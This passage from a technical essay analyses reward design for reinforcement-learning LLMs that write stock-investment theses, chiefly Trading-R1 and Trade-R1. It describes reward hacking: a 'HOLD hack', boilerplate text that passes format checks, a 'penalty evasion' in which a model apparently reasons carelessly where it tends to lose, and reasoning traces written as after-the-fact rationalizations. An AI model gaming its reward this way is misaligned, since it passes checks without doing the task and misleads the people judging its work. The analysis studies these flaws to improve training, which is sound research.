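With the table as printed, a model that cannot read the evidence scores highest by always answering "buy". GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so these averages do not enter the update directly, but over many prompts "buy" comes out ahead more often than the other ratings. The bias comes mostly from the label proportions. If all five labels were equally common, "buy" would still be the best constant answer, but its lead over "sell" would shrink from 0.87 to 0.10. With the rows and columns swapped,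 "hold" is narrowly the best constant answer. Xiao and colleagues would not want that, since Trading-R0, their failed earlier version, explicitly penalized what they call the "HOLD hack", in which the model avoids risk by never committing itself.

A model that predicted every label correctly would earn 1.0 a day, so the trained model has plenty to gain from using the evidence and won't necessarily always say "buy". But a thin or ambiguous prompt should push it toward buying, and a confident thesis could then accompany what is really a default decision.

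The table also discourages the two extreme ratings. "Strong buy" scores 0.25 more than "buy" if the label is "strong buy", and 0.25 or 0.50 less for every other label. It therefore has a higher expected reward than "buy" only when the model puts the chance of a "strong buy" label above 50%, and that label occurs on 15% of days. The same threshold applies to "strong sell", a label that occurs on 3% of days. A model that maximized this reward would mostly use the three middle ratings, although Xiao and colleagues chose five so that the rating could express conviction and set the size of the position.

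### Trade-R1's ten-day excess return

Sun and colleagues do without labels of this kind. Their model picks a small portfolio of stocks, and the market part of its reward is

r = Σ wᵢ(ρᵢ − ρ_index) − 2 × 0.15%,

where ρᵢ is the return of stock i over the next ten days, ρ_index is the return of the benchmark index over the same days, and wᵢ is the stock's share of the portfolio by market capitalization. Suppose the model picks two companies worth 300 billion and 100 billion yuan. The first gains 5%, the second loses 3% and the index gains 1%. The excess returns are 4% and −4%, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the portfolio beats the index by 2%. After costs of 0.3% for buying and selling, r is 1.7%.

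| | Trading-R1 | Trade-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 3, 7 and 15 days, combined | 10 days |
| Compared with | The same security on other days | The market index |
| Trading costs | None | 0.3% for buying and selling |
| Volatility | Divides by it | No adjustment |
| Result | One of five labels | A percentage |

This formula has three advantages. It is clearly forward-looking, it uses a profit that an investor could roughly have earned, and it scores a purchase that only matches the index as a 0.3% loss. Trading-R1's labels include no benchmark, so a fall in the whole market can label most of its stocks as sells on the same day, regardless of each company's news. Trading-R0's outcome reward was closer to Trade-R1's because it used excess returns and subtracted trading costs. It also ignored small moves and limited the effect of large ones.

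Trade-R1 has no such limits or volatility adjustment, so its reward can favor a much riskier stock for a slightly higher expected return. Suppose one stock has an expected excess return of 1% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 0.8% with a standard deviation of 4%. The first earns more reward on average, though most investors would prefer the second. Extreme returns can also dominate a GRPO group. If seven of eight answers break even and the eighth happens to include a stock that gains 30%, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, however good their picks were. In Trading-R1, a 30% gain can earn no more reward than any other strong buy.

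Subtracting the index doesn't remove all of the market's influence either, because some stocks regularly move more than the market. If the index rises 5% in ten days, a stock that tends to move 1.5 times as much should gain 7.5%. The model would then get a reward of 2.2% after costs, even with no insight into the company. GRPO's comparison within a group removes only the part of the market trend that affects every answer equally. If one answer picks volatile technology companies and another picks utilities, the first tends to earn a higher reward when the market rises.

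The reward can also include risk directly. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) train an agent that trades on prices and technical indicators and writes no thesis. The agent's reward adds the annualized return to two measures of return relative to market risk, then subtracts downside deviation, a measure of volatility that counts only losses. For portfolio returns of 3%, −1%, 2% and −3%, the downside deviation is the square root of (1 + 9)/4, or about 1.6%.

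Unlike Trading-R1's division by volatility, this reward treats a sudden gain differently from a sudden loss. But it requires a series of portfolio returns, and a single investment thesis has only one outcome. A developer who used it for theses would have to score a run of decisions together, which would make it even harder to tell which thesis was responsible for the result.

### How little one return reveals

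Suppose that well-argued purchases beat the index by 0.5% on average over ten days, and that their excess return over that period has a standard deviation of 6%, or about 1.9% a day. In Sun and colleagues' notation, r* is 0.5% and the noise ξ has a standard deviation twelve times as large.

If returns are normally distributed, the chance of a gain is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds −0.5/6, which is about 53%. A purchase with no edge gains 50% of the time. Someone who initially gave a purchase a 50% chance of having an edge should therefore raise that estimate only to 51.6% after seeing a gain. If Trade-R1's costs of 0.3% must still be subtracted from the edge, the chance of a gain falls to 51.3%.

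The size of a return carries only slightly more information than its direction. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. If returns have a standard deviation of 6%, it would take 576 independent purchases to bring the standard error down to 0.25%. An average gain of 0.5% would then be two standard errors above zero, a common minimum for treating a result as more than chance.

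Trading-R1's adjustments barely change this. Dividing by volatility scales the edge and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays at one to twelve. Sorting the result into labels does not help either. If an ordinary day has a 47% chance of a "buy" or "strong buy" label, an edge of this size raises it to about 50%. Combining the 3-day, 7-day and 15-day returns adds less information than combining three separate periods would, because each longer period includes the shorter ones. If daily returns are independent, the 3-day and 7-day returns have a correlation of about 0.65.

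Holding several stocks can make the return less noisy. If Trade-R1's model picked five stocks with independent excess returns and weighted them equally, the standard deviation would fall from 6% to 2.7% and the chance of a gain would rise to 57%. But weighting by market capitalization can remove most of this benefit. If one company makes up 90% of the portfolio and four small ones share the rest, the standard deviation is still 5.4%. The reward then depends almost entirely on one stock, even if the model argues for all five in its thesis.

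### How many outcomes 100,000 samples contain

Averaging over many cases reduces noise, but Trading-R1's roughly 100,000 samples cover only 4,956 stock-days (14 securities over 354 days), with about 20 prompts for each. The prompts for a stock-day include different sources in different orders. This teaches the model to cope with missing or rearranged information, but they all have the same label.

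Repeating a label doesn't make it more reliable. If 20 samples had independent noise, averaging them would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 6% to 1.3%. When the samples share one outcome, they all have the same noise, so averaging leaves the standard deviation at 6%.

Sampling repeated answers in GRPO has the same limitation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each of the 20 prompts, as in Trade-R1's group size, so that training scores 160 theses against one label. If the stock rose because of an unexpected takeover bid, every "buy" answer benefits, whatever reasons it gives. With more answers, the model could learn more precisely which ratings agree with the label, but not whether the label was the result of luck.

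The 4,956 stock-days are not independent outcomes either, because 7-day returns that start one day apart share six of their seven days. The 354 days contain only 50 non-overlapping 7-day periods, or 700 across all 14 securities, and only 23 non-overlapping 15-day periods, or 322 across all 14. The securities also move together, since they include several of the largest technology companies and two funds, SPY and QQQ, that own many of the same stocks. If their average correlation were 0.4, the 14 securities would provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones for judging a strategy that mostly buys. The 50 weekly periods would then amount to about 113 independent outcomes, far fewer than the 576 in the example above.

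The training data may be even smaller, because the 354 days cover every trading day from January 2024 to May 2025, including the three months (63 trading days) that Xiao and colleagues set aside for the backtest. Excluding those days leaves 4,074 stock-days.

Despite these figures, the model could learn something from returns. Some kinds of evidence may give an edge larger than 0.5%, and a model that already knows a lot about companies needs fewer examples than one starting from nothing. But a small edge would be very hard to find in so few outcomes, and the model has many chances to learn patterns specific to the period instead, such as that Nvidia usually went up.

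Trade-R1 has more variety in its outcomes. Its training year has about 240 trading days, and Sun and colleagues pair each day's news with 15 investment styles, such as looking for dividends or distressed companies. That makes about 3,600 prompts and, with eight answers each, nearly 29,000 theses. Different answers can pick different stocks from the whole Chinese market, so their luck is partly independent and some of it averages out. But all the theses come from the same year, which contains only about 24 separate ten-day periods. If small companies or banks happened to do well in a few of those periods, thousands of theses could earn a reward for the same luck.

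## Adding, gating and scaling the two scores

GRPO needs one reward per answer, so a developer who scores both the thesis and the return must combine the scores into one number. Trading-R1 and Trade-R1 use three formulas for this. In the table, s is the thesis score from 0 to 1 and r is the excess return after costs.

| Method | Formula | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | λ_struct × structure + λ_evid × evidence + λ_dec × decision | Trading-R1 |
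| Fixed bonus | r + 2s | Trade-R1 |
| Gate | r(0.5 + s) if r is positive, r(2 − s) otherwise | Trade-R1 |

The weighted sum and the fixed bonus add the scores, so a better thesis earns the same extra reward whatever the trade returns. The gate multiplies them, so the thesis score affects the reward more when the price moves further. Sun and colleagues train one model with the bonus and another with the gate.

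### Trading-R1's missing weights

Xiao and colleagues say only that the three weights are non-negative and that users can adjust them to suit the application. They don't give the values they used. In their formulas, the decision reward is the entry in the decision matrix times λ_dec, and the total then multiplies that reward by λ_dec again. Taken literally, this squares the weight, so 0.5 acts as 0.25 and 2 acts as 4.

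The −1.5 penalty for an answer without a readable decision goes through only the second multiplication. Xiao and colleagues chose that figure to match the penalty for a call in the wrong direction, but the two are comparable only if λ_dec is 1. When λ_dec is 0.5, the penalty is 0.75 for a missing decision and 0.56 for the worst possible mistake.

They also warn that their hybrid reward can make training unstable. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, however, reports that for a model of similar size on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hybrid rewards made training faster and steadier than either all-or-nothing or continuous rewards alone. But every GSM8K problem has a known answer, so none of the combined scores was as noisy as a stock return.

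### Why a weight is not the same as influence

Even the missing values would not show how much each score affects training, because GRPO compares answers only within a group. If the reward is a weighted sum, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = Σₖ (wₖσₖ / σ) zᵢₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of score k, σₖ is that score's standard deviation within the group, and σ is the standard deviation of the total reward. The last term, zᵢₖ, is the number of standard deviations by which answer i beats the group's average on score k. A score's influence is therefore its weight times its spread within the group.

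Suppose all three of Trading-R1's weights are 1 and the correct label is "buy". The model writes four theses:

| Rating | Structure | Evidence | Decision | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1.0 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.79 |
| Buy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.09 |
| Buy | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| Hold | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1.19 |

The standard deviations are 0 for structure, 0.16 for evidence and 1 for the decision. Evidence has about a sixth of the decision's influence despite their equal weights, and would need a weight of 6.3 to match the decision. Structure has no influence once every answer earns full marks for formatting, because it then adds the same constant to each reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes that constant. The structure score still discourages answers from dropping their headings, because an answer that did so would lose marks that the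 others keep.

Each score's influence also changes from one prompt to the next. When every answer makes the same decision, the text scores alone determine the advantages, even with a weight as low as 0.01, so a model that always recommends the same stock would learn only how to write about it.

The same problem occurs outside finance. *Decomposer* (2026), on converting written music into computer programs, warns that high-variance scores can dominate the advantage regardless of the weights the developer intended. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting score between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty, which has a different scale. When the two were added before normalization, the certainty measure outweighed the voting score in the training update by roughly ten to one, and accuracy fell.

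The closest parallel to Trading-R1 is a tool-use experiment in *GDPO*, where Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Trading-R1 similarly has a decision score from −2.25 to 1 and text scores of at most 1. In the *GDPO* experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it never produced the right format, probably because the division enlarges small format differences whenever the answers are equally correct.

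Adjusting the weights may not help much if one goal is far easier than the other. In a mathematics experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded a model for answering correctly and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens. The model learned to write short answers within about 100 training steps, but its accuracy fell at first. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a larger model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. In Trading-R1, formatting is far easier than choosing the right rating.

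The remedy is to normalize each score separately within the group, add the weighted results, and rescale the total across the training batch. In the four-thesis example, before the final rescaling, this would give the well-evidenced "hold" an advantage of 0.26 and the "buy" with weaker evidence 0.37. Evidence would then have as much influence as the decision, which is enough to reinforce the "hold" even though that rating is wrong.

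In tool use, the method raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for the smaller of two models. It may work less well for investment theses, because normalizing the thesis score separately would enlarge trivial differences between a judge model's scores in every group, not just those with tied returns.

### The units of Trade-R1's bonus

Sun and colleagues say they multiply s by 2 "to balance magnitudes", but they don't give the units of r. A 4% return could enter the formula as 4 or as 0.04, and that choice determines which score has more weight.

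Suppose returns within a group have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The untrained model's thesis scores had a standard deviation of 0.17 on Chinese test data, which is only a rough guide because it measures spread across many prompts rather than within one group. Doubling it gives 0.33. If r is in percent, the return then has about nine times the influence of the thesis, so the formula is close to return-only training. If r is a decimal, the thesis has about eleven times the influence of the return, and the same formula is close to rubric-only training.

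The two scores would balance if returns within a group had a standard deviation of 0.33. That is 0.33 percentage points if returns are recorded in percent, or 33% if they are recorded as fractions. Neither is plausible for small portfolios held for ten days. Sun and colleagues may have rescaled the returns first, but they don't mention it.

We can't infer the units from the results either. The model trained with the bonus averaged 0.956 for its theses on Chinese stocks, against 0.437 for Market-Only, so the bonus clearly had an effect. But even a small bonus could produce this gap over many updates, because it pushes in the same direction each time while the luck in returns partly cancels out.

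Sun and colleagues also say the bonus gives a steady incentive whatever the market's volatility. This is true of r + 2s itself, but GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so the incentive to reason well is weakest when the sampled portfolios' returns differ most. With r in percent, raising s by 0.1 adds nearly 0.2 to an answer's advantage if the group's returns have a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.03 if the standard deviation is 6.

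Adding also hides the difference between an answer with a higher return and one with a better thesis. With r in percent, a 2% gain with a thesis score of 0.1 gets a reward of 2.2, and so does a 0.4% gain with a score of 0.9. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, proves that GRPO gives equal advantages to answers with equal weighted sums, whatever the individual scores. If a higher value of one score offsets a lower value of the other in most of a group's answers, their sums are nearly equal. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which turns minor noise into large advantages. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) attributes this risk to rewards with negative covariance.

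### How the gate works

The gate multiplies a gain by a factor that rises with the thesis score and a loss by a factor that falls with it:

| Thesis score s | Gain multiplied by | Loss multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

A better thesis always earns more, either through a larger reward or through a smaller penalty. One can rewrite both halves of the gate as a single formula:

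reward = 1.25r + |r|(s − 0.75).

The gate is thus also a sum. It adds a bonus when the thesis score is above 0.75 and a penalty when it is below, both in proportion to the size of the price move. Unlike the fixed bonus, the gate is almost unaffected by the choice of units. Writing returns as decimals instead of percentages divides every reward by 100, and GRPO's normalization cancels that out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator.

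The word "gate" suggests that bad reasoning blocks the reward, and Sun and colleagues say that their method rewards only logically grounded output. But a thesis with a score of 0 still keeps half of any gain. Suppose a badly argued purchase with a score of 0.2 gains 4% by luck, and a soundly argued one with a score of 0.9 loses 4%. The rewards are

4 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 2.8 and −4 × (2 − 0.9) = −4.4.

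The lucky bad thesis scores 7.2 points higher, compared with 8 under return-only training. Both multipliers are always positive, so any gain scores higher than any loss, regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

The gate can change how two gains rank. A soundly argued purchase that gains 2% earns 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, the same as a badly argued one that gains 4%. The next table groups these three answers with a badly argued small loss and gives the advantages under each formula.

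| Answer | r | s | Return only | r + 2s, in percent | r + 2s, as decimals | r × s | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly argued gain | 4% | 0.2 | 1.24 | 1.08 | −1.11 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Sound gain | 2% | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Badly argued loss | −1% | 0.3 | −0.41 | −0.65 | −0.88 | 0.01 | −0.51 |
| Sound loss | −4% | 0.9 | −1.40 | −1.29 | 0.95 | −1.61 | −1.39 |

The gate narrows the gap between the two gains but barely reduces the penalty on the sound loss. Only the fixed bonus with returns in decimals reinforces the sound loss, because returns then barely affect the combined score.

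### Why plain multiplication backfires

The simpler formula r × s gives a better thesis a larger reward for a gain, but also a larger penalty for a loss. A 4% loss brings a penalty of 3.6 points with a thesis score of 0.9 and only 0.4 with a score of 0.1. In the last table, r × s gives the badly argued loss a slightly positive advantage, so training would reinforce it.

Sun and colleagues call this penalty evasion and test for it by training a model on r × s. That model's theses scored an average of 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. The gated model's theses averaged 0.966 on losing trades.

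They conclude that the r × s model learned to lower its thesis score when it was losing money. It cannot have done so directly, because it writes the thesis before the price moves. It may have learned to recognize situations where it usually loses and to reason carelessly in them. Or careless theses may have led to worse trades, in which case part of the gap would be evidence that the thesis score predicts returns.

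A simpler effect could explain why both averages are so far below the untrained model's 0.897 on Chinese stocks. Under r × s, the average reward for raising s depends on the average return, which is close to zero, while under the gate it depends on the average size of the return, ignoring sign. If returns after costs average 0.2% with a standard deviation of 6%, raising s by 0.1 adds an average of 0.02 points under r × s and 0.48 under the gate. Training with r × s therefore barely rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning grounded, even if it could not foresee any losses.

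The comparison supports avoiding r × s, but it does not isolate the asymmetry that Sun and colleagues want to test, because the two formulas also differ on gains. On gains, r × s can remove the whole reward, while the gate removes at most half. Training a third model on r(0.5 + s) for both gains and losses would have separated the two changes.

### Does the gate reduce noise?

Sun and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the gate helps a model learn from noisy returns. It has five steps:

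1. A return is the sum of a part that the reasoning justifies, r*, and random noise with a mean of zero.
2. Under return-only training, the variance of the training update is proportional to the variance of that noise.
3. If a trade gains by luck rather than sound reasoning, r* is near zero and the thesis score is low, because the stated reasons cannot account for the gain.
4. The gate multiplies such a gain by about 0.5, which cuts the variance to a quarter.
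5. The gate multiplies a well-reasoned gain by up to 1.5, so the ratio of signal to noise improves overall.

In the fourth step, Sun and colleagues mistakenly say that the gate dampens the reward signal by 75%. A factor of 0.5 halves the signal and reduces the variance by 75%. They also overlook, in the fifth step, that multiplying a return by 1.5 enlarges its noise as much as its signal, so the signal-to-noise ratio for any one thesis stays the same.

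The argument also applies only to gains. A thesis with a score of 0 has its gains halved and its losses doubled. If its returns are pure noise, symmetric around zero, the average squared reward is (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125 times the return's variance. For normally distributed returns, subtracting the square of the average reward gives a reward variance of about 1.77 times the return's variance. The gate increases the reward variance of badly argued trades when losses are included. The increase is smallest at a thesis score of 0.75, where the reward's variance is 1.56 times as large as the return's.

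Neither figure matters much on its own, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The gate reduces the influence of bad reasoning only if the group also includes better reasoning. If all eight answers to a prompt gain money with a thesis score of 0.2, the gate multiplies every reward by 0.7 and the advantages are the same as in return-only training.

The rest depends on the third step, but none of the judge model's three comparisons shows whether a gain was luck. A low score can reasonably count against a thesis, since an invented fact is unlikely to be the reason a stock rose. But a high score doesn't show that a gain was earned. In the earlier example of a purchase with a 0.5% edge and a 6% standard deviation, sound purchases gain about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for purchases without an edge. Most of the gains on sound purchases would have happened without the edge,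 and the gate multiplies them by up to 1.5.

Whether the gate helps therefore depends on how well the thesis score predicts returns. Suppose half of all purchases have that 0.5% edge and half have none, and the gate multiplies every return by one of the argument's factors, 1.5 or 0.5. If the higher factor always goes to purchases with an edge, the ratio of the average reward to its standard deviation rises by 34%. If the thesis score is unrelated to the edge, the ratio falls by 11%, because unequal factors add variance without adding information.

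Training also weakens any filtering the gate does. The gated model's theses score 0.974 on average on Chinese test data, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the gate multiplies nearly every gain, lucky or not, by about 1.47 and nearly every loss by about 1.03.

The rewritten formula better explains the high thesis scores. If returns are pure noise with a 6% standard deviation, a thesis that scores 1 receives an average reward of 1.2 points, and a thesis that scores 0 receives an average of −3.6. The 4.8-point difference is nearly ten times the 0.5% edge. Because the gate strongly rewards a high thesis score even when the score is unrelated to returns, the improvement in the scores is not evidence that the gate filtered out luck.

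### A reason to pick volatile stocks

For thesis scores above 0.75, the gate multiplies gains by a larger factor than losses, so it rewards volatility. At a score of 0.95, it multiplies gains by 1.45 and losses by 1.05. A stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 2% then has an average return of zero but an average reward of (2.9 − 2.1)/2 = 0.4. If the stock gains or loses 10% instead, the average reward is 2.

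Because of this effect, the model can earn a higher average reward by choosing a stock with a worse expected return. Suppose one stock has an expected excess return of 0.3% with a standard deviation of 4%, and another has −0.5% with a standard deviation of 12%. If returns are normally distributed and the thesis score is 0.95, the average reward is about 1.0 for the first stock and 1.3 for the second. When the thesis score is below 0.75, the gate favors the less volatile stock instead, but the untrained model already averaged 0.897 on Chinese stocks.

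GRPO removes some of this preference for risky picks. As in the earlier example, a single large gain among seven answers that earn zero gets an advantage of 2.65, whatever its size. A single large loss gets −2.65, so dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the extra reward for a gain. The preference remains when risky picks gain and lose in the same group. In a group of four answers that all score 0.95, two quiet ones earn zero, one risky one gains 10% and another loses 10%. The risky answers get advantages of 1.52 and −1.29, which average 0.11, while the quiet ones each get −0.11.

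The reported drawdowns are consistent with the gated model tending to pick riskier stocks, but do not prove it. On Chinese stocks, Sun and colleagues report average maximum drawdowns of 12.04% for the gated model and 10.86% for Market-Only, with standard deviations across training runs of only 0.13 and 0.11 points. But the model trained with the fixed bonus had almost the same drawdown as the gated model, 11.97%, even though its reward does not favor volatility as the gated reward does. On American stocks, the gated model's drawdown (5.40%) was slightly smaller than Market-Only's (5.61%). Drawdown also depends on the timing of losses and on how closely the stocks move together. Comparing the volatility of the stocks each model picked would be a more direct test, but Sun and colleagues do not report it.

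### Paying for reasoning only when the result is good

In *ReCode* (2025), a paper on code generation, a learned grader scores the model's reasoning, but that score counts only if the finished program runs correctly. Trade-R1 does the reverse, using the reasoning to scale the outcome. Under ReCode's rule, the model gets no credit for a persuasive explanation if its program fails, which removes one way to hack the reward. Among programs that work, the reasoning score can still separate the better from the worse.

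Liu, Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to answer length by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct. With separate normalization, this raised a model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under ordinary GRPO, which lacks separate normalization, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy fell or stayed the same on the other four benchmarks.

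In finance, the equivalent would be to add the thesis score to the reward only if the trade beats the index. This would avoid the flaw in r × s, since a lower thesis score would never reduce a penalty. But a program that fails its tests usually contains a mistake, while a losing trade often does not. In the 53% example, 47% of sound theses would get no credit for their reasoning, and unsound theses would qualify for credit almost as often as sound ones. The condition would make the thesis score depend on luck, which the score was supposed to correct for.

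A developer who wants a well-reasoned thesis that loses money to earn more reward than a poorly reasoned one that makes money has to reward reasoning regardless of the return, and give it a large weight. Suppose the reward is r + ks, where r is the return in percent and s is the judge's score. The loss of 4% with a score of 0.9 then ranks above the gain of 4% with a score of 0.2 only if k is above 11.4. At that weight, a difference of 0.1 in the judge's score counts for more than a percentage point of return. A narrower option is to replace the whole reward with a fixed penalty when the model fabricates a fact, as Chai and colleagues do in general forecasting. This would prevent a thesis with invented facts from being rewarded for a lucky trade, but an accurate thesis with bad reasoning could still be rewarded for one.

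## Teaching form before outcomes

A developer can also separate the thesis score from the market score by training on them at different times. Staged training rewards form first, then evidence, then market-aligned decisions. Xiao and colleagues used this approach for Trading-R1 after their first version, Trading-R0, mixed both kinds of reward from the start and failed.

### Why Trading-R0 failed

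Trading-R0 went through one round of supervised fine-tuning and then one round of reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues wanted to know whether strict control of the model's output would force it to reason well. They controlled both the finished thesis and the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before the thesis. One format check gave its highest score to a trace with five to seven sections of equal length, each between 160 and 220 words. Another gave a bullet point half marks for being there, and full marks if it also had two pairs of quotation marks and one pair of parentheses, whatever was inside them.

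Xiao and colleagues report three problems:

1. The format and market rewards competed. The model swung between satisfying the format rules and making noisy guesses about the market, and the reward curves spiked and collapsed.
2. Strict format rules produced empty text. Some outputs had clean headers and balanced sections filled with boilerplate, while the investment analysis was nonsensical or missing.
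3. Narrow scoring thresholds discouraged depth. The model learned to write the shortest text that passed the checks.

They conclude that developers should stage different types of reward rather than mix them, and that format rules should leave the model some freedom.

Only the first problem is about timing. Boilerplate would still pass the checks if format were the only reward, and training on format alone might even encourage it. The other two problems need better checks. For example, the printed formula for scoring trace length gives 0.5 for 300 words, rises to 0.75 just below 800 words and then drops back to 0.5. The drop may be a misprint, but as written the formula gives a model no reason to write more than 800 words.

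GRPO could explain the swings, since a score that doesn't vary within a group has no effect on the update. Once every answer passes the format checks, only the market reward drives the update. If those noisy updates cause some answers to fail the checks, the format score varies again and affects later updates. Xiao and colleagues don't publish the reward curves, so readers can't check whether Trading-R0 followed this pattern.

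Xiao and colleagues report that Trading-R1 trained more stably, but staging was not the only change. They also loosened the format rules, added supervised examples before each stage and replaced Trading-R0's excess-return reward with the five volatility-adjusted labels. If they computed those labels from past prices, as the printed formula implies, the model had a much easier target than a future return, and that alone could have made training more stable.

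### Trading-R1's three stages

Trading-R1 starts from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to reason. In each stage, the model first imitates example theses, then practices with a reward, and finally trains on a selection of its own outputs, a step called self-distillation.

| Stage | Examples to imitate | What the reward targets | Outputs kept for self-distillation |
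|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Unfiltered output from Qwen and OpenAI models | Organized sections | Those with a clear structure |
| Claims | Theses that argue from evidence | Opinion, quote and source | Those with "professional and faithful claims" |
| Decision | Theses that lead to a recommendation | Agreement with the label | Those with the right direction |

The examples at the start of each stage are meant to keep the model from forgetting what it has learned. Xiao and colleagues say that without them, models forgot the structure from earlier stages and relied on superficial patterns.

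The model's trace for a sample thesis on Microsoft, with price data up to May 1, 2025, includes a plan for "5-7 analysis sections" and "4-7 bullet points per section", the exact ranges that earn full marks. The trace also refers to "the specified XML format", so the prompt probably contains at least some of these rules, and the model may have needed little reinforcement learning to follow them.

The content is less reliable. One bullet calls the price trend clearly bullish and cites a supposed quotation that gives the 50-day average price as $388.54 and the 200-day average as $411.72. The same quotation claims that the 50-day average is now above the 200-day average, a pattern traders call a golden cross and treat as a sign of rising prices. The numbers contradict the claim, but the bullet can still earn full marks for evidence because it has an opinion, a quote and a source.

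### Staged or mixed?

Xiao and colleagues write that rewards must be "staged rather than mixed", but they also say that Trading-R1's reward integrates structure, evidence and decision. There are three ways to read this:

- Each stage uses only its own reward. The decision stage is then return-only training (provided the labels use future prices), and the model can lose its format without losing any reward.
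- Every stage uses all three rewards. Trading-R1 then mixes its rewards just as Trading-R0 did, and only the examples change from stage to stage.
- Each stage adds a reward to the earlier ones. The decision stage then uses all three.

The last reading fits best because it is consistent with both the stages and the combined formula. But it changes the lesson of Trading-R0 from "do not mix" to "do not mix until the form is stable".

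It also fits the problems that Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Besides the instability of the hybrid reward, they say that too much reinforcement learning may erode the format learned from the examples. The sizes of the rewards may explain why. If the three weights are equal, leaving the tables out of every section lowers the reward by 0.04 points, while changing a wrong "hold" to a correct "buy" raises it by 2. GRPO reinforces every token of a high-scoring answer, so if a correct "buy" happens to have no tables, the model also becomes more likely to leave them out. The penalty for drifting from the supervised model slows this erosion but doesn't necessarily stop it.

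Xiao and colleagues do not report how many steps or examples each stage used, or whether the reward weights changed between stages. They also don't test another order or train a model with all the rewards at once. They did train one version with only supervised fine-tuning and another with only reinforcement learning, but these test whether both methods are needed, not which reward should come first.

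### Writing the reasoning after the answer

The supervised examples come from a method that Xiao and colleagues call reverse reasoning distillation. Distillation usually means training a small model on a stronger model's output. Commercial reasoning models often hide their full reasoning, so Xiao and colleagues reconstruct it from the answer:

1. They give a reasoning model such as o3-mini or o4-mini the data for one company on one day, and collect its final recommendation.
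2. A second model, the planner, receives the data and the recommendation and infers the main steps that could have led from one to the other.
3. A smaller model, such as GPT-4.1-nano, explains how each type of data, such as news or financial statements, contributes to the decision.
4. A program joins these pieces into one reasoning trace.

The planner is given the first model's recommendation and only has to make it look reasonable. The trace may therefore be a rationalization, with reasons chosen because they support the answer, and it does not record how the first model reached that answer.

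Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they made each thesis support a decision consistent with that day's price-based label. They may have discarded recommendations that disagreed with the label or asked for a thesis that supported it. If the recommendations had the same mix of ratings as the labels but were otherwise unrelated to them, only 28% would match exactly, and the first method would discard the other 72%.

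The labels probably matter more than the commercial models' judgment. In the paper's three-month backtest, o4-mini lost money on all six securities and o3-mini lost money on three. The test was short, but it gives little reason to think their recommendations were worth copying without the labels.

Matching theses to labels creates another problem because the labels change much faster than some of the evidence. A company publishes financial statements once a quarter, or about every 63 trading days. At the target frequencies, the label would be "buy" or "strong buy" on about 30 of those days, "hold" on 24 and "sell" or "strong sell" on 9. The same balance sheet therefore has to appear in theses for all these decisions. It could be honest to write that the company is sound but its stock is a poor purchase this week. But the third step is to explain how each type of data contributed to the decision,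 which encourages the smaller model to read the balance sheet as good news on "buy" days and bad news on "sell" days.

A model trained on such examples may learn to pick a side early and interpret all the evidence as support for it. The Microsoft trace may show a little of this. The model calculates a price-earnings ratio of 131.5, then one of about 12, then one of 47.1, as it revises its assumption about which period the earnings cover. The final thesis uses 47 and calls the valuation reasonable. A careful analyst would have settled which period the earnings cover before judging the price, but a single sample cannot show that the training examples caused this mistake.

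Like all supervised learning, the method uses known answers, and reasons chosen in hindsight are sometimes the right ones. If strong cloud sales often come before a rise in the share price, many theses will cite them in support of a purchase, and the model can learn the connection. The method also gives a small model thousands of long, organized examples at low cost. But it works best when a wrong argument is hard to fit to the right answer, as in mathematics, where a false step usually leads to a false result. It suits investing less well, because a capable language model can write a plausible case for either side of a trade on most days.

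### When luck selects the examples

Self-distillation in the decision stage has a similar weakness. The model writes new theses, and Xiao and colleagues keep those that predicted the right direction. On a day labeled "buy", they keep every thesis that recommends buying, even if its reasons are bad or invented.

The filter therefore does little to improve the reasoning. If half of the model's purchases are well argued and have the 0.5% edge from the earlier example, and the other half have no edge, keeping only the profitable ones raises the well-argued share from 50% to less than 52%. Sampling more theses for the same day doesn't help, because they all pass or fail on the same price move.

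The filter may also add to the model's bias toward buying. "Buy" and "strong buy" make up 47% of the labels, and the two sell ratings make up 15%. The paper doesn't explain how the filter treats "hold", which has no direction. If the filter drops those days and the model is right equally often on buy and sell labels, about three-quarters of the remaining examples recommend buying.

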